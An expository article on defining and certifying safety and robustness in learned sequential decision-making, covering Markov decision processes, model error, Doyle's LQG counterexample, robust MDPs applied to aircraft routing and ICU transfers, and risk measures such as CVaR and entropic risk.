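# Defining and certifying the safety and robustness of learned decision-making systems

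## Safety, robustness and model error in sequential decisions

A learned decision-making system is a program that chooses one action after another using a rule that an algorithm found in records of past decisions or by trial and error in a simulator. Researchers have built such systems to fly drones, set insulin doses, move robot arms and operate software on a user's behalf. People who depend on these systems want them to be safe and robust, but each word has several exact definitions that do not always agree. Proving that a system meets one of these definitions also requires a model of the world, and that model will be wrong somewhere. How much of the proof still holds depends on the definition and on the kind of error.

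### A cart on a ramp

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For example, a cart that carries parcels up a ramp has two states, upright and tipped over. While upright, it can make a slow run, which earns 2 points and never tips the cart, or a fast run, which earns 3 points even if the cart tips at the end, which happens with probability p. A tipped cart is out of service for good.

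A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. The return is the total reward over one run of the policy, usually with later rewards discounted. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey, write the standard objective as

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

the expected sum of rewards r under policy π, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, the cart that always goes slowly has a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. For the cart that always goes fast, the expected return V satisfies V = 3 + 0.9(1 − p)V, so V = 3/(0.1 + 0.9p). If p is 2%, that comes to 25.4 and speed pays. If p is 10%, it comes to 15.8 and speed does not. The two policies tie at about 5.6%, so the whole decision rests on a number that nobody can look up.

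There are two common ways to learn the policy. Offline methods work from a fixed log. They use the fraction of fast runs that ended in a tip as p, which gives a best guess about the environment called the nominal model, and then solve for the best policy under that model. Online methods let the policy act and shift it towards actions that brought high returns, typically in a simulator because tipping real carts is expensive. The simulator also has a value of p, set by whoever built it. Larger systems use neural networks and often have no explicit model, but the policy they learn is still one that does well in the environment represented by the log or simulator.

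### Harm and performance

In ordinary usage, safety concerns harm, while robustness concerns performance when conditions differ from those assumed. Qi and colleagues make the same distinction and add that robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient.

Training a policy under varied physics is not sufficient to make it safe. In *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust learning methods, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained several policies to open a drawer with a simulated robot arm. One policy was trained with domain randomisation, which between episodes varied the cabinet's mass by up to 20%, the drawer's damping by up to half, and the delay before an action takes effect by up to two steps. It scored 99.6% on the task but exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode. A second method, which penalises the policy when its safety cost is uncertain, matched that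 score and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes. The first policy's training objective did not include joint strain, and varying the physics could not make up for that omission.

A system can also be safe without being robust. If the cart has a tilt sensor and parks whenever the reading looks unfamiliar, it harms nobody on a windy day but delivers nothing. Similarly, the dead man's handle on a train stops the train if the driver falls asleep, which is safe but doesn't get the passengers to their destination. This kind of safety is available only where stopping is harmless. A drone that shuts off its motors in mid-air falls, so for a drone some robustness is part of safety.

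Researchers use the term "robustness" more loosely than this. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls it a "highly overloaded term" and uses it for policies that avoid failure under stronger noise than they met in training, whereas earlier work often meant that the return stays high. The drawer policy is robust in the second sense. Anyone who claims that a policy is robust therefore has to say which quantity is maintained.

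### Risk, and uncertainty about the risk

Engineers have traditionally treated safety as the inverse of risk, and risk as probability multiplied by severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this use of "risk" in risk analysis to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, objected that this definition leaves out deficiencies in knowledge. Every stated risk is an estimate, and some estimates are much worse than others.

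The objection relies on the distinction in decision theory between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or only vaguely known, and sometimes the possible outcomes are too. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the risk analysis, sinking is so unlikely that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the chance that it is itself wrong.

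One can assign a probability to the analysis being wrong and include it in the calculation, and some decision theorists hold that probability can express all uncertainty. But for the unsinkable ship, the answer would then depend almost entirely on that probability, for which there are no data. The old distinction would remain as a difference between well-supported and unsupported probabilities.

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, applied the distinction between risk and uncertainty to 24 principles from the safety engineering literature, including safety reserves, and argued that it makes important aspects of these methods easier to understand. A safety reserve, such as building a bridge for twice its maximum load, protects against both loads that engineers can estimate and mistakes in their theory. On this view, safety means reducing both the risk of harm and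 the uncertainty about that risk.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, brought the definition into machine learning, and Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, developed it further. Its three parts are harm, risk and epistemic uncertainty. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if the loss exceeds some threshold, so a badly chosen news story is not a safety matter. Risk is the expected loss. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that somebody could remove in principle, though perhaps not in practice. The usual training objective, low average error on a sample, addresses only risk, and does so incompletely, because an average describes many uses and a given patient or cart owner may see only a few. If each fast run has a 2% chance of tipping the cart, ten runs carry an 18% chance of at least one tip.

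One log of the cart's fast runs records 200 tips in 10,000 runs, and another records one tip in 50. Both give an estimated tip rate of 2%, so a definition based on estimated risk alone would not distinguish them. However, the 95% confidence interval is 1.7% to 2.3% for the long log and 0.05% to about 10.6% for the short one. With the long log, running fast is clearly worthwhile because the whole interval is below the break-even rate of 5.6%. With the short log, the true rate could be well above break-even.

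Möller and Hansson distinguish uncertainty from risk, whereas Havtil, the Norwegian safety regulator, includes uncertainty in its definition of risk. Havtil finds probability times consequence too narrow and defines risk as the consequences of an activity together with the associated uncertainty. This seems to be a disagreement about words. A more serious limitation is that reducing both risk and uncertainty sets no level at which a system becomes safe, and doesn't determine how much extra risk is acceptable for a given reduction in uncertainty. Formal definitions have to settle this, whether they cap an average, cap a probability, use a risk measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or forbid certain states outright. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls treating safety as a single concept a common mistake.

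### Four ways for a model to be wrong

The simplest error comes from having too little data. Suppose the true tipping rate is 10% and the log holds 20 fast runs. There is a 12% chance that none of them ended in a tip, in which case the nominal model gives tipping a probability of zero. More runs eventually fix this, but in a realistic MDP every combination of state and action needs its own data, and some hardly ever occur. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that where there are no samples, the learned function depends entirely on the assumptions built into the method.

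Misspecification, in which none of the models under consideration is the true one, is worse because more data do not fix it. For example, fast runs might heat the brakes, so that the third in a row is the dangerous one. A model with two states cannot represent heat, so a million runs would only give a very precise estimate of a fixed probability, when the real probability changes with heat. Hansson gives a real example from structural engineering. Test data on materials often cannot distinguish between two standard families of distributions that agree closely in the middle but differ enormously in the tails, where the failures occur.

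Lanzani (2023), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, considers a central bank that weighs two models, one in which monetary policy affects unemployment and one in which inflation has no systematic effect on it. The real economy follows neither. Lanzani proves that an agent who learns in this situation without concern for misspecification can end up with a lower long-run average payoff than a safe guarantee would have given. Watson and Holmes (2016), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, review one response, which is to test a decision against every model within some distance of the approximate one. A set of models over which a guarantee must hold is called an uncertainty set. It helps if this set contains the true model, but the way the set is constructed does not ensure that.

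Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the data and the conditions in use. A perfect model of the dry ramp may be wrong once it rains. The policy can also cause the shift itself, because a log from cautious drivers contains few of the situations into which a bolder policy will steer the cart. Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust methods with 6 standard ones over 220 altered conditions. The scores of both groups fell as the shifts grew. On a scale that sets two reference returns at 0 and 100, the robust group's lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest shifts to 5.1 under the harshest.

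Finally, the observations may be faulty. In an MDP the policy receives the true state, but a real cart relies on a tilt sensor, which can stick. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a camera-based robot policy to insert a battery into a computer mouse, then tested it under eight kinds of disturbance. It kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the heaviest blur. A change in brightness that altered the images about seven times as much as the blur had almost no effect on performance, so the size of a sensor fault is a poor predictor of how much harm it does.

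These errors also occur together. When the same benchmark combined several shifts, the strongest offline and online methods both fell below half of their normal scores.

### Why the best policy for a model is a fragile one

Optimisation can turn a small model error into a large loss of performance. In the earlier example, the log holds 20 fast runs and the true tipping rate is 10%. The planner chooses speed if the log contains at most one tip, which happens 39% of the time. It then predicts a return of at least 20.7 but gets 15.8. If the planner can choose among ten equally dangerous ramps, with 20 runs logged on each, the chance that at least one looks safe enough for speed is above 99%. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the planner picks the most favourable one, and the favourable estimates are mostly wrong. A talk at a 2019 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS called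 the probability that a decision's true expected cost exceeds the predicted one "out-of-sample disappointment". This probability is close to 1 in the ten-ramp example.

An older result from control theory shows that the trouble can arise without noisy estimates. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control applies to systems with linear equations, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, where the controller receives only a noisy measurement. The optimal controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter and then multiplies the estimate by fixed gains. By the 1970s theorists knew that the optimal gains have a generous stability margin if the controller receives the state directly. The loop stays stable even if the actuator has half its assumed strength, or many times that strength. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no stability margin is guaranteed once the filter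 is in the loop.

The proof is a counterexample with two state variables:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w,  ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w,  y = x₁ + v.

Here u is the control, y the measurement, and w and v are noise. Let q be the weight that the cost puts on state errors and σ the intensity of w, and define f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The optimal controller has feedback gains f and filter gains d. Now suppose the actuator has m times the strength that the designer assumed, so that m = 1 means the model is exact. The loop can be stable only if

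1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

For f = d = 10, the range is 0.92 to 1.01, so an actuator slightly more than 1% too strong makes the system unstable. Neither f nor d can fall below 4, so the upper limit never exceeds 1.0625. As q and σ grow, both ends of the range approach 1. *no gain margins lqg* (2017), which works through the algebra, compares this with the controller that measures the full state, which is stable for every m above 0.2 when f = 10.

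The optimal controller is this brittle because the cost it minimises assumes m = 1. The cost ignores performance at m = 1.01, so the optimal controller can give up all its margin for error there for a small gain at exactly 1. The counterexample does not show that every LQG design is fragile. Its disturbance hits both state variables at once, which is unusual, and Doyle concluded only that designers must check the margins of each design. He also suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise, which deliberately gives up some optimality. Domain randomisation is similar. The drawer-opening policy was trained with the arm's control gains scaled by factors from 0.9 to 1.1, so its training did not assume m = 1.

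### What to ask of a guarantee

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control provably minimizes expected cost for the given model, but the proof does not guarantee stability under a slightly different model. Four questions reveal such gaps in any guarantee for a learned system: what property is guaranteed, under which assumptions, what certificate (a proof or a statistical bound) supports it, and what must be given up to obtain it.

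Suppose the cart's owner wants a guarantee that a fast run tips the cart at most 5% of the time. If runs are independent and the ramp stays the same, 59 fast runs without a tip certify this at 95% confidence, because a cart with a 5% tipping rate would complete all 59 less than 5% of the time. Rain would void the certificate because it changes the ramp. A cart whose true tipping rate is 2% ought to go fast, but it passes this test only 30% of the time. When it fails, its owner keeps to slow runs and gives up about a fifth of the return. This loss is called conservatism, which means performance given up because a guarantee covers possibilities that do not occur.

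## Worst-case planning with estimated probabilities: transferring patients to intensive care

Planning with a single best estimate favours actions whose risks the data happen to understate. One remedy is to consider every model that is plausible given the data and judge each policy by its worst performance under any of them. Hospitals face this problem when deciding whether to move ward patients who may suddenly deteriorate to intensive care. An early transfer can save a life, but it takes up a scarce bed, and the chance of deterioration is only an estimate.

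Suppose a patient's condition in six hours is worth 100 if stable and 0 if it has deteriorated. With a 10% chance of deterioration, waiting on the ward has an expected value of 90. An early transfer has a certain value of 85, after a deduction for using the intensive care bed, so waiting looks better. But if the records are also compatible with a 20% chance of deterioration, the expected value of waiting could be as low as 80. A planner that chooses the option with the highest worst-case value would therefore transfer the patient.

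### The robust Bellman recursion

A robust MDP applies this comparison to whole policies. Let R(π, P) be the expected return of policy π under transition probabilities P, and let U be the uncertainty set. The robust problem is

max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ].

Worst-case planning protects against wrong probabilities but not against bad luck. Under the worst model, a patient who waits has a one in five chance of deteriorating, and the figure of 80 is an average over the cases where the patient deteriorates and those where the patient does not.

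Comparing all policies one by one is hopeless in anything but a toy problem. Planners solve ordinary MDPs with the Bellman recursion, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Iyengar (2005), and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, put a minimum inside it:

v(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ) ].

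U(s, a) is the set of plausible probabilities of the next state s′ after action a in state s. For the patient, taking the minimum lowers the 90 for waiting to 80, so the maximum is 85.

To solve the equation, a program starts from any guess at v, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, because averages, minima and maxima cannot widen the largest gap between two guesses. At γ = 0.95, about 90 rounds reduce any starting error a hundredfold. The robust policy chooses, in each state, the action that attains the maximum in the final round. Nilim and El Ghaoui calculated that the extra work over ordinary planning grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

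For the cart on the ramp, the robust policy depends on the length of the log. With the long log, the highest plausible tipping rate is 2.3%. At that rate, always going fast returns 24.9 and going slowly returns 20, so the robust policy goes fast. With the short log, the highest plausible rate is 10.6%, which lowers the return from going fast to 15.4, so the robust policy goes slowly.

The recursion lets the worst-case probabilities change at each step, although the real ones may be fixed. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that this does not change the value of a discounted problem with an infinite horizon. With a finite horizon, it can make the answer too pessimistic, but in a discounted problem the excess pessimism shrinks geometrically as the horizon lengthens.

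### From counts to an uncertainty set

*Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, by Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, applied the method to routing flights around storms in the early 2000s. Weather accounted for about 80% of air traffic delay in the United States in June 2000 and June 2001. Dispatchers treated forecast storms as solid obstacles, but the forecasts had a false-alarm rate of 75%, so aircraft often flew around clear air.

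In the test case, an aircraft must fly 360 nautical miles at 480 miles an hour. A possible storm zone lies across the route 160 miles out and extends 192 miles to either side. New weather information arrives every 15 minutes, so a policy can send the aircraft towards the zone and turn it later if the storm persists. In past records, a storm was still there 15 minutes later 80% of the time, and clear air stayed clear 75% of the time.

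The estimates of 80% and 75% are the ones that make these records most probable. The uncertainty set also admits other transition probabilities, as long as they satisfy

Σ Nᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ ≥ β,

where Nᵢⱼ counts the moves from state i to state j. The left-hand side is the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the records are under p. With enough data, twice its drop below the maximum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, and the designer can use this to choose β. For 95% confidence and two unknown probabilities, the permitted drop is 3.0. The chance that a storm persists can then be anything from 69.1% to 88.5%, and it would take about four times as many records to halve that range.

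The same region can also be described using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(f‖p) = Σ f log(f/p), which measures how badly the probabilities p fit the observed frequencies f. For each state, the set contains every p whose divergence from the data is below some limit. Nilim and El Ghaoui preferred such sets to a separate interval for each probability because they thought intervals described statistical error poorly and led to very conservative policies. Finding the inner minimum reduces to a search over a single number. For a convex set, this minimum is also a risk measure of the next state's value.

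Avoiding the storm zone made the flight 51.5% longer. With correct probabilities, ordinary planning cut the expected delay to 8.02%. Nilim and colleagues put the delay from ordinary planning at 25.1% or more when the probabilities contained errors, and robust planning reduced it by almost 10 percentage points. The robust program took 8.32 seconds, compared with 3.83 for the ordinary one. Both become impractical beyond about ten storms, because each additional storm doubles the number of weather states.

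The size of the benefit deserves some caution, because most of the plotted comparison of delays covers errors that the 200 observations practically rule out. The best-fitting probabilities have a log-likelihood of −106 and the 95% region ends at −109, but the plot extends to about −260. However, the delays change fastest near the best fit, which suggests that even small errors matter.

### What the confidence level guarantees

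If the set has a known confidence level, the worst-case value becomes a certificate. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) uses a history of observations to construct a region that contains the true parameters with probability 1 − δ. The policy with the best worst case over that region then achieves at least its worst-case value with confidence of at least 1 − δ, because if the true model is in the region, the policy's return cannot be lower than the minimum over the region.

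This guarantee still holds after the optimisation that misled the ordinary planner in the example with ten dangerous ramps. For 95% confidence on all ten ramps together, the planner can allow a 0.5% chance of error on each. A ramp with no tips in 20 runs could then still have a tipping rate as high as 23%, above the break-even rate of 5.6%. The robust planner therefore goes slowly on every ramp, which is correct because the true rate of 10% is also above break-even.

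It would do the same if all ten ramps were perfectly safe, because 20 runs are too few to establish that. The certificate also depends on the true model having the assumed form. If a cart's brakes heat up, the tipping rate can change during a run, so a 95% region around a fixed rate does not give 95% confidence about the return.

### Why tractable sets are pessimistic

The recursion takes a separate minimum for every state and action. This gives the right answer only if a single model in the set can attain all those minima at once. Researchers call a set rectangular if the probabilities for different states can vary independently, like the sides of a rectangle. In an sa-rectangular set, the probabilities for different actions in the same state also vary independently, whereas in an s-rectangular set they can share an error.

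The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) collect the main results. If the set is closed, convex and s-rectangular, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, although it may have to choose at random between actions. If the set is sa-rectangular, the policy need not randomise. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time.

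The proof of hardness uses the well-known problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. A walker moves along the links of a network with n nodes and earns 1 point whenever it is at its starting node. The uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities that respect the links and for which the probabilities of entering each node also add up to 1. This last condition ties the states together, so the set is not rectangular. It also keeps the average time between visits to the start at n steps or fewer, so the discounted return is always at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). The minimum reaches that bound only if the walker can come back after exactly n steps every time, which requires a round trip through all the nodes. An algorithm that could compute the worst case would therefore also solve the round-trip problem.

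The tractable version of the problem uses a convex set of models, which removes the benefit of learning which model is true. Suppose that one of two buttons always leads to a prize of 1 on the next step and the other never does. A player can press one button every second step but does not know which is which. With γ = 0.9, the best policy that ignores the past presses at random and has a return of 2.37, while a policy that remembers the first result gets 4.29. But a convex set that contains both possibilities must also contain their mixtures, including a model in which each button leads to the prize half the time. Under that model there is nothing to learn, so the worst-case value drops back to 2.37.

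Rectangularity adds further pessimism because it ignores constraints that link one period to another. Suppose a patient has to get through a day and then a night, and the records establish only that the two probabilities of deterioration add up to 20%. Either could be 20%, but not both. If the outcome is worth 100 when the patient stays stable and 0 otherwise, the true worst-case expected value is 80. A rectangular set allows 20% in both periods, which lowers that value to 64.

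The same thing happens when a planner builds the set from likelihoods. In the storm example, the joint region permits a total drop of 3.0 in log-likelihood, but the recursion allows a drop of 3.0 in each of the two states. The resulting worst model has a total drop of 6.0, so it lies outside the region. The confidence guarantee still holds because the enlarged set contains the original one, but the policy now also guards against models that the joint region excludes.

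### A model of ward patients

Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) used a set with linked errors to study early transfers to intensive care in *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers*. Grand-Clément, Chan and colleagues (2023) published the journal version as *Robustness of Proactive Intensive Care Unit Transfer Policies*. The data covered 296,381 hospitalisations at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. The team kept only medical patients admitted through the emergency department and removed faulty records, which left 174,632 hospitalisations.

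Every six hours, software at these hospitals updates each patient's score, which estimates their risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. The study divides the scores into ten severity groups, and each of the five most severe groups holds about 2% of patients. In the MDP, a patient is in one of these groups, and every six hours the decision is whether to transfer them to intensive care. A patient who isn't transferred can move to any other group, recover, die, or crash, meaning they urgently need intensive care. A transfer ends the process with a fixed reward.

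The rewards reflect both patients' health and the use of beds. Recovery on the ward is worth 5,000 points, recovery after an early transfer 3,800, recovery after a crash 3,200, and death 600 or less. In this model, 48% of patients who crash die, compared with 0.09% of those transferred early. Nobody can measure the right number of points, and changing the reward for recovery after an early transfer by about 5% in either direction is enough to change the best robust policy.

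Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an optimal policy transfers every patient at or above some severity threshold. Roughly, the conditions are that sicker patients have worse prospects when they leave the ward and are less likely to remain there for another six hours. If these conditions hold throughout the uncertainty set, an optimal robust policy also uses such a threshold.

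The team reports that its data meet the conditions, but this is hard to reconcile with the published rewards. With those rewards, the second condition requires the chance of remaining on the ward to fall by about 24% from each group to the next. Patients who never needed intensive care stayed for 81 hours on average, which implies a chance of more than 90% of remaining from one period to the next. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so threshold policies may still be optimal. They are also easy for a hospital to follow, whether or not they are optimal.

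Even without these conditions, the robust policy transfers every patient the nominal policy transfers. The reward for a transfer is fixed, whereas the value of waiting depends on the uncertain probabilities, so taking the worst case lowers only the value of waiting, as in the example where 90 became 80 and the sure 85 did not change. With the study's numbers, the nominal policy transfers the five sickest groups, about 10% of patients, and the robust policy adds the next group, which raises the share to 27%.

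That result depends on which option's outcome is uncertain. If an early transfer could turn out worse than expected, say 75 instead of 85 because the unit is crowded, waiting, at 80, would again be the more cautious choice.

### Errors that move together

The team expected errors in different severity groups to have common causes, such as an underlying disease that makes patients in several groups deteriorate faster. To represent this, they wrote each row of the transition matrix as a mixture of eight factors:

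Tᵢⱼ = Σ uᵢₗ wₗⱼ, summed over l = 1 to 8.

Each factor wₗ is a set of probabilities for where a patient goes next, and the weight uᵢₗ is its share in group i. The weights are fixed, and only the factors are uncertain. If a factor worsens, every group that uses it worsens in proportion to its weight there, and no group's probabilities can change entirely independently of the others. Although the uncertainty set is not rectangular across patient states, the factors vary independently, and an algorithm that Goyal and Grand-Clément published in 2018 finds the optimal robust policy efficiently. Eight was the smallest number of factors for which the team found an approximation to the estimated matrix within its 95% confidence intervals.

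They computed the worst matrix for each of 11 threshold policies in the one-patient model, then used these matrices to simulate a whole hospital with a limited number of intensive-care beds. For comparison, they drew 20 matrices at random from the confidence intervals.

| Transition probabilities | Change in deaths | Change in length of stay | Intensive-care occupancy when 27% of patients transfer |
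|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random matrices | at most 8.8%, up or down | at most 2.8%, up or down | within 1.6% of the nominal level |
| Worst case, small factor set | up 18–23% | up by at most 2.5% | 74.0% |
| Worst case, larger factor set | up 40–50% | up by at most 5.0% | 76.7% |
| Worst case, rectangular set | up 40–50% | up by at most 5.0% | 77.8% |

The small set allows each probability to rise by at most 0.08 percentage points above the factor approximation. Patients face these probabilities every six hours, so even small increases accumulate. Over an average stay of 90 hours, an extra 0.08-point risk of death per period adds about 1.2 percentage points, compared with average mortality of 3.2% in the records. Random errors do much less damage because they partly cancel out, whereas in the worst case they are all in the harmful direction.

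Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that random sensitivity tests can be misleading. They defend worst-case planning by arguing that parameters inside the confidence intervals are as likely as the nominal ones. This is statistically wrong, because likelihood falls towards the edge of an interval, and many parameters are much less likely to be at their unfavourable edges together than one is alone. A better defence is that a common cause, such as a new virus, could shift many probabilities in the same direction, which independent random draws would hardly ever do.

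In the worst cases of the rectangular set, transferring the sickest few groups reduced both deaths and the occupancy of intensive care, which was odd because transfers use intensive care beds. In the worst matrix, the chance of recovery was lower and the chance of death higher in all ten groups at once, each at the limit of its interval. The team considered this combination unlikely and put more weight on the factor sets. The worst matrices of all three sets were about equally far from the estimated one, so the difference in results came from the shape of the sets, not their size.

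None of the factor-set figures has the confidence guarantee of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. The team based the small set on the narrowest of the ten groups' intervals, which is optimistic. The width of the larger set depends partly on how many artificial matrices the analyst generates, and in one of its worst cases 20 of the 130 probabilities fell outside their 95% intervals. Even within each set, the simulated harm is not an upper limit for the hospital, because the matrices are the worst for the one-patient model and others could be worse for a full ward.

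### When caution means fewer transfers

Suppose the hospital wants average occupancy in intensive care to stay below 72%, and picks the threshold policy with the fewest deaths among those that meet this limit. If it plans with the nominal probabilities, it would transfer 27.1% of patients. But in the worst case within the small set, occupancy under that policy is 74.0%. If the hospital requires the limit to hold in the worst case, it would transfer only 10.2% of patients, for an occupancy of 71.9%.

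Robustness leads to fewer transfers under the occupancy limit but more in the one-patient model. Both calculations are correct; they differ because the worst case for a patient's expected reward is deteriorating while waiting, whereas the worst case for the supply of beds is a ward where many patients crash and need them. Grand-Clément and colleagues advise hospitals to transfer slightly more patients when the probabilities are uncertain, but this follows only if the goal is to protect the individual patient's health. Their more stable finding is that transferring the sickest 10% or so reduces deaths without much effect on occupancy. It also held when they changed the simulation so that patients queued for a bed instead of displacing someone already in intensive care.

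The one-patient model does not track other patients or free beds. It represents competition for beds only by giving transfers a lower reward, which stays the same regardless of how many beds are free. The model also gives all transferred patients the same 0.09% chance of dying, although the hospital simulation uses 6.84% for the sickest group. It allows only two actions, while in practice an alert may lead to closer monitoring, fluids, or a decision to stop life support.

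A wider uncertainty set would not necessarily make up for these omissions. The study uses the records of patients whom doctors left on the ward to estimate what happens to patients who wait. If doctors had already transferred patients who looked sicker than their scores indicated, the patients who stayed were healthier than others with the same score. Waiting would then look safer than it is, and more records of the same kind would narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong value.

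## Planning for the worst outcomes: a conditional value-at-risk algorithm and its refutation

The objective in a robust MDP is still an average, taken under the worst plausible model. Someone who owns a single delivery drone may care more about the bad days than about the average. Risk measures, which turn a random outcome into one number, can give those days extra weight. A widely used one is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) presented an algorithm and claimed to prove that it finds the policy with the best CVaR. Other groups built on the algorithm for years. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) then showed that the proof was wrong, using a counterexample with a single choice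 between two actions.

### Scoring a bad day

Suppose a day of drone deliveries can end in three ways.

| Outcome | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 90% | 100 |
| Damaged parcel | 6% | 40 |
| Crash | 4% | −200 |

The mean return is 84.4. Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the largest number z for which the chance of a return below z is at most α. At α = 5%, VaR is 40, because the return is below 40 on only 4% of days but below 100 on 10%.

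CVaR at 5% averages over the worst 5% of days. These are the 4% with a crash and another 1% with a damaged parcel, so the CVaR is (4 × (−200) + 1 × 40)/5 = −152.

The entropic risk measure of a return X is

−(1/λ) log E[ exp(−λX) ].

The exponential gives low returns more weight, and λ controls how much more. As λ approaches 0, the measure approaches the mean, and as λ grows, it approaches the worst outcome. With λ = 0.01, the measure is 40.5 for the drone's day, which is close to the VaR only by coincidence.

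### Coherent measures

In 1999, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four axioms that any sensible measure of financial risk should satisfy, and called the measures that satisfy them coherent. Monotonicity requires that a policy which does at least as well as another in every outcome also scores at least as well. Translation invariance requires that a guaranteed bonus of c points raises the score by c. Positive homogeneity requires that doubling every return doubles the score. The last axiom, which favors diversification, requires that two activities together score at least as well as the sum of their separate scores.

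*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) argues that robots should use such measures too. Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs their robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk, and the axioms become conditions on a reasonable deposit. They add two more conditions: costs that rise and fall together get no discount for diversification, and robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit. The mean, the worst case and CVaR meet all six conditions.

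Some popular risk measures can favour a controller that is sometimes worse than the alternative and never better. Suppose one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the disturbance, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. A robot that minimises the mean plus the variance of the cost will choose the second controller, because it scores 3.44 and the first scores 3.75.

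VaR violates the diversification axiom. If a drone has a 4% chance of a crash that costs 200, a deposit based on VaR at 5% is zero. Two such drones that crash independently have a 7.8% chance of at least one crash, so their combined deposit is 200. VaR also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes in the tail are. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, VaR at 30% ranks a controller with a 20% chance of costing 10 billion above one that never costs more than 3, because of a difference of 0.01 in a more common outcome. Banking regulators had similar concerns, and in 2014 the Basel Committee replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

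The case for the axioms is weaker for robots than for banks. Majumdar and Pavone concede that diversification means little in low-level control, where a humanoid robot cannot treat keeping its torso upright and keeping its gaze on target as separate investments. They defend positive homogeneity on the grounds that scaling losses only changes their units, but the axiom also applies when the actual losses grow tenfold, and an owner who can bear one crash may not be able to bear ten. Entropic risk violates both of these axioms. However, it handles a change of units correctly if λ is rescaled to match, so violating positive homogeneity is not obviously a defect.

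### An adversary who changes the probabilities

Coherent measures have a second description, which connects them to robust planning. For every coherent measure ρ on a finite set of outcomes, there is a closed, convex set Q of probability distributions such that

ρ(X) = min over q in Q of E_q[X].

The score is therefore the mean return under the worst distribution in Q, as chosen by an imaginary adversary. Such a minimum rewards diversification because an adversary who faces two activities at once must use one distribution for both, and so cannot do more damage than two adversaries who each choose their own. Proving the converse, that every coherent measure has this form, takes some convex analysis.

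For CVaR, the set Q contains every distribution q that satisfies

q(ω) ≤ p(ω)/α for every outcome ω,

where p is the nominal distribution. To minimise the mean, the adversary raises the probability of the worst outcome to its limit, then that of the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other permitted choice would leave some probability on an outcome when a worse one still had room. At α = 5% the adversary can multiply a probability by 20. The chance of a crash rises from 4% to 80%, and the remaining 20% goes to a damaged parcel. The mean is then 0.8 × (−200) + 0.2 × 40 = −152, as before. In general, the adversary deletes all but the worst fraction α of outcomes and scales up what is left by 1/α, so the mean becomes the average of that worst fraction.

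For entropic risk, the adversary can choose any distribution but has to pay for departing from p. The price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q‖p) divided by λ:

entropic risk = min over q of [ E_q[X] + D(q‖p)/λ ].

To prove this, let q* be the distribution proportional to p(ω) exp(−λX(ω)). Writing out the logarithms shows that, for any q, the bracket equals the entropic risk plus D(q‖q*)/λ. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the minimum is at q*. For the drone, q* has a 44% chance of a crash. This lowers the mean to −36.6, and adding the adversary's penalty of 77.1 gives a total of 40.5.

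The entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) uses the same divergence but caps it at log(1/α) instead of charging for it. Unlike entropic risk, it is coherent.

| Measure | Score of the drone's day | Adversary's chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 84.4 | 4% |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.01 | 40.5 | 44% |
| CVaR, α = 5% | −152 | 80% |
| EVaR, α = 5% | −192 | 97% |
| Worst outcome | −200 | 100% |
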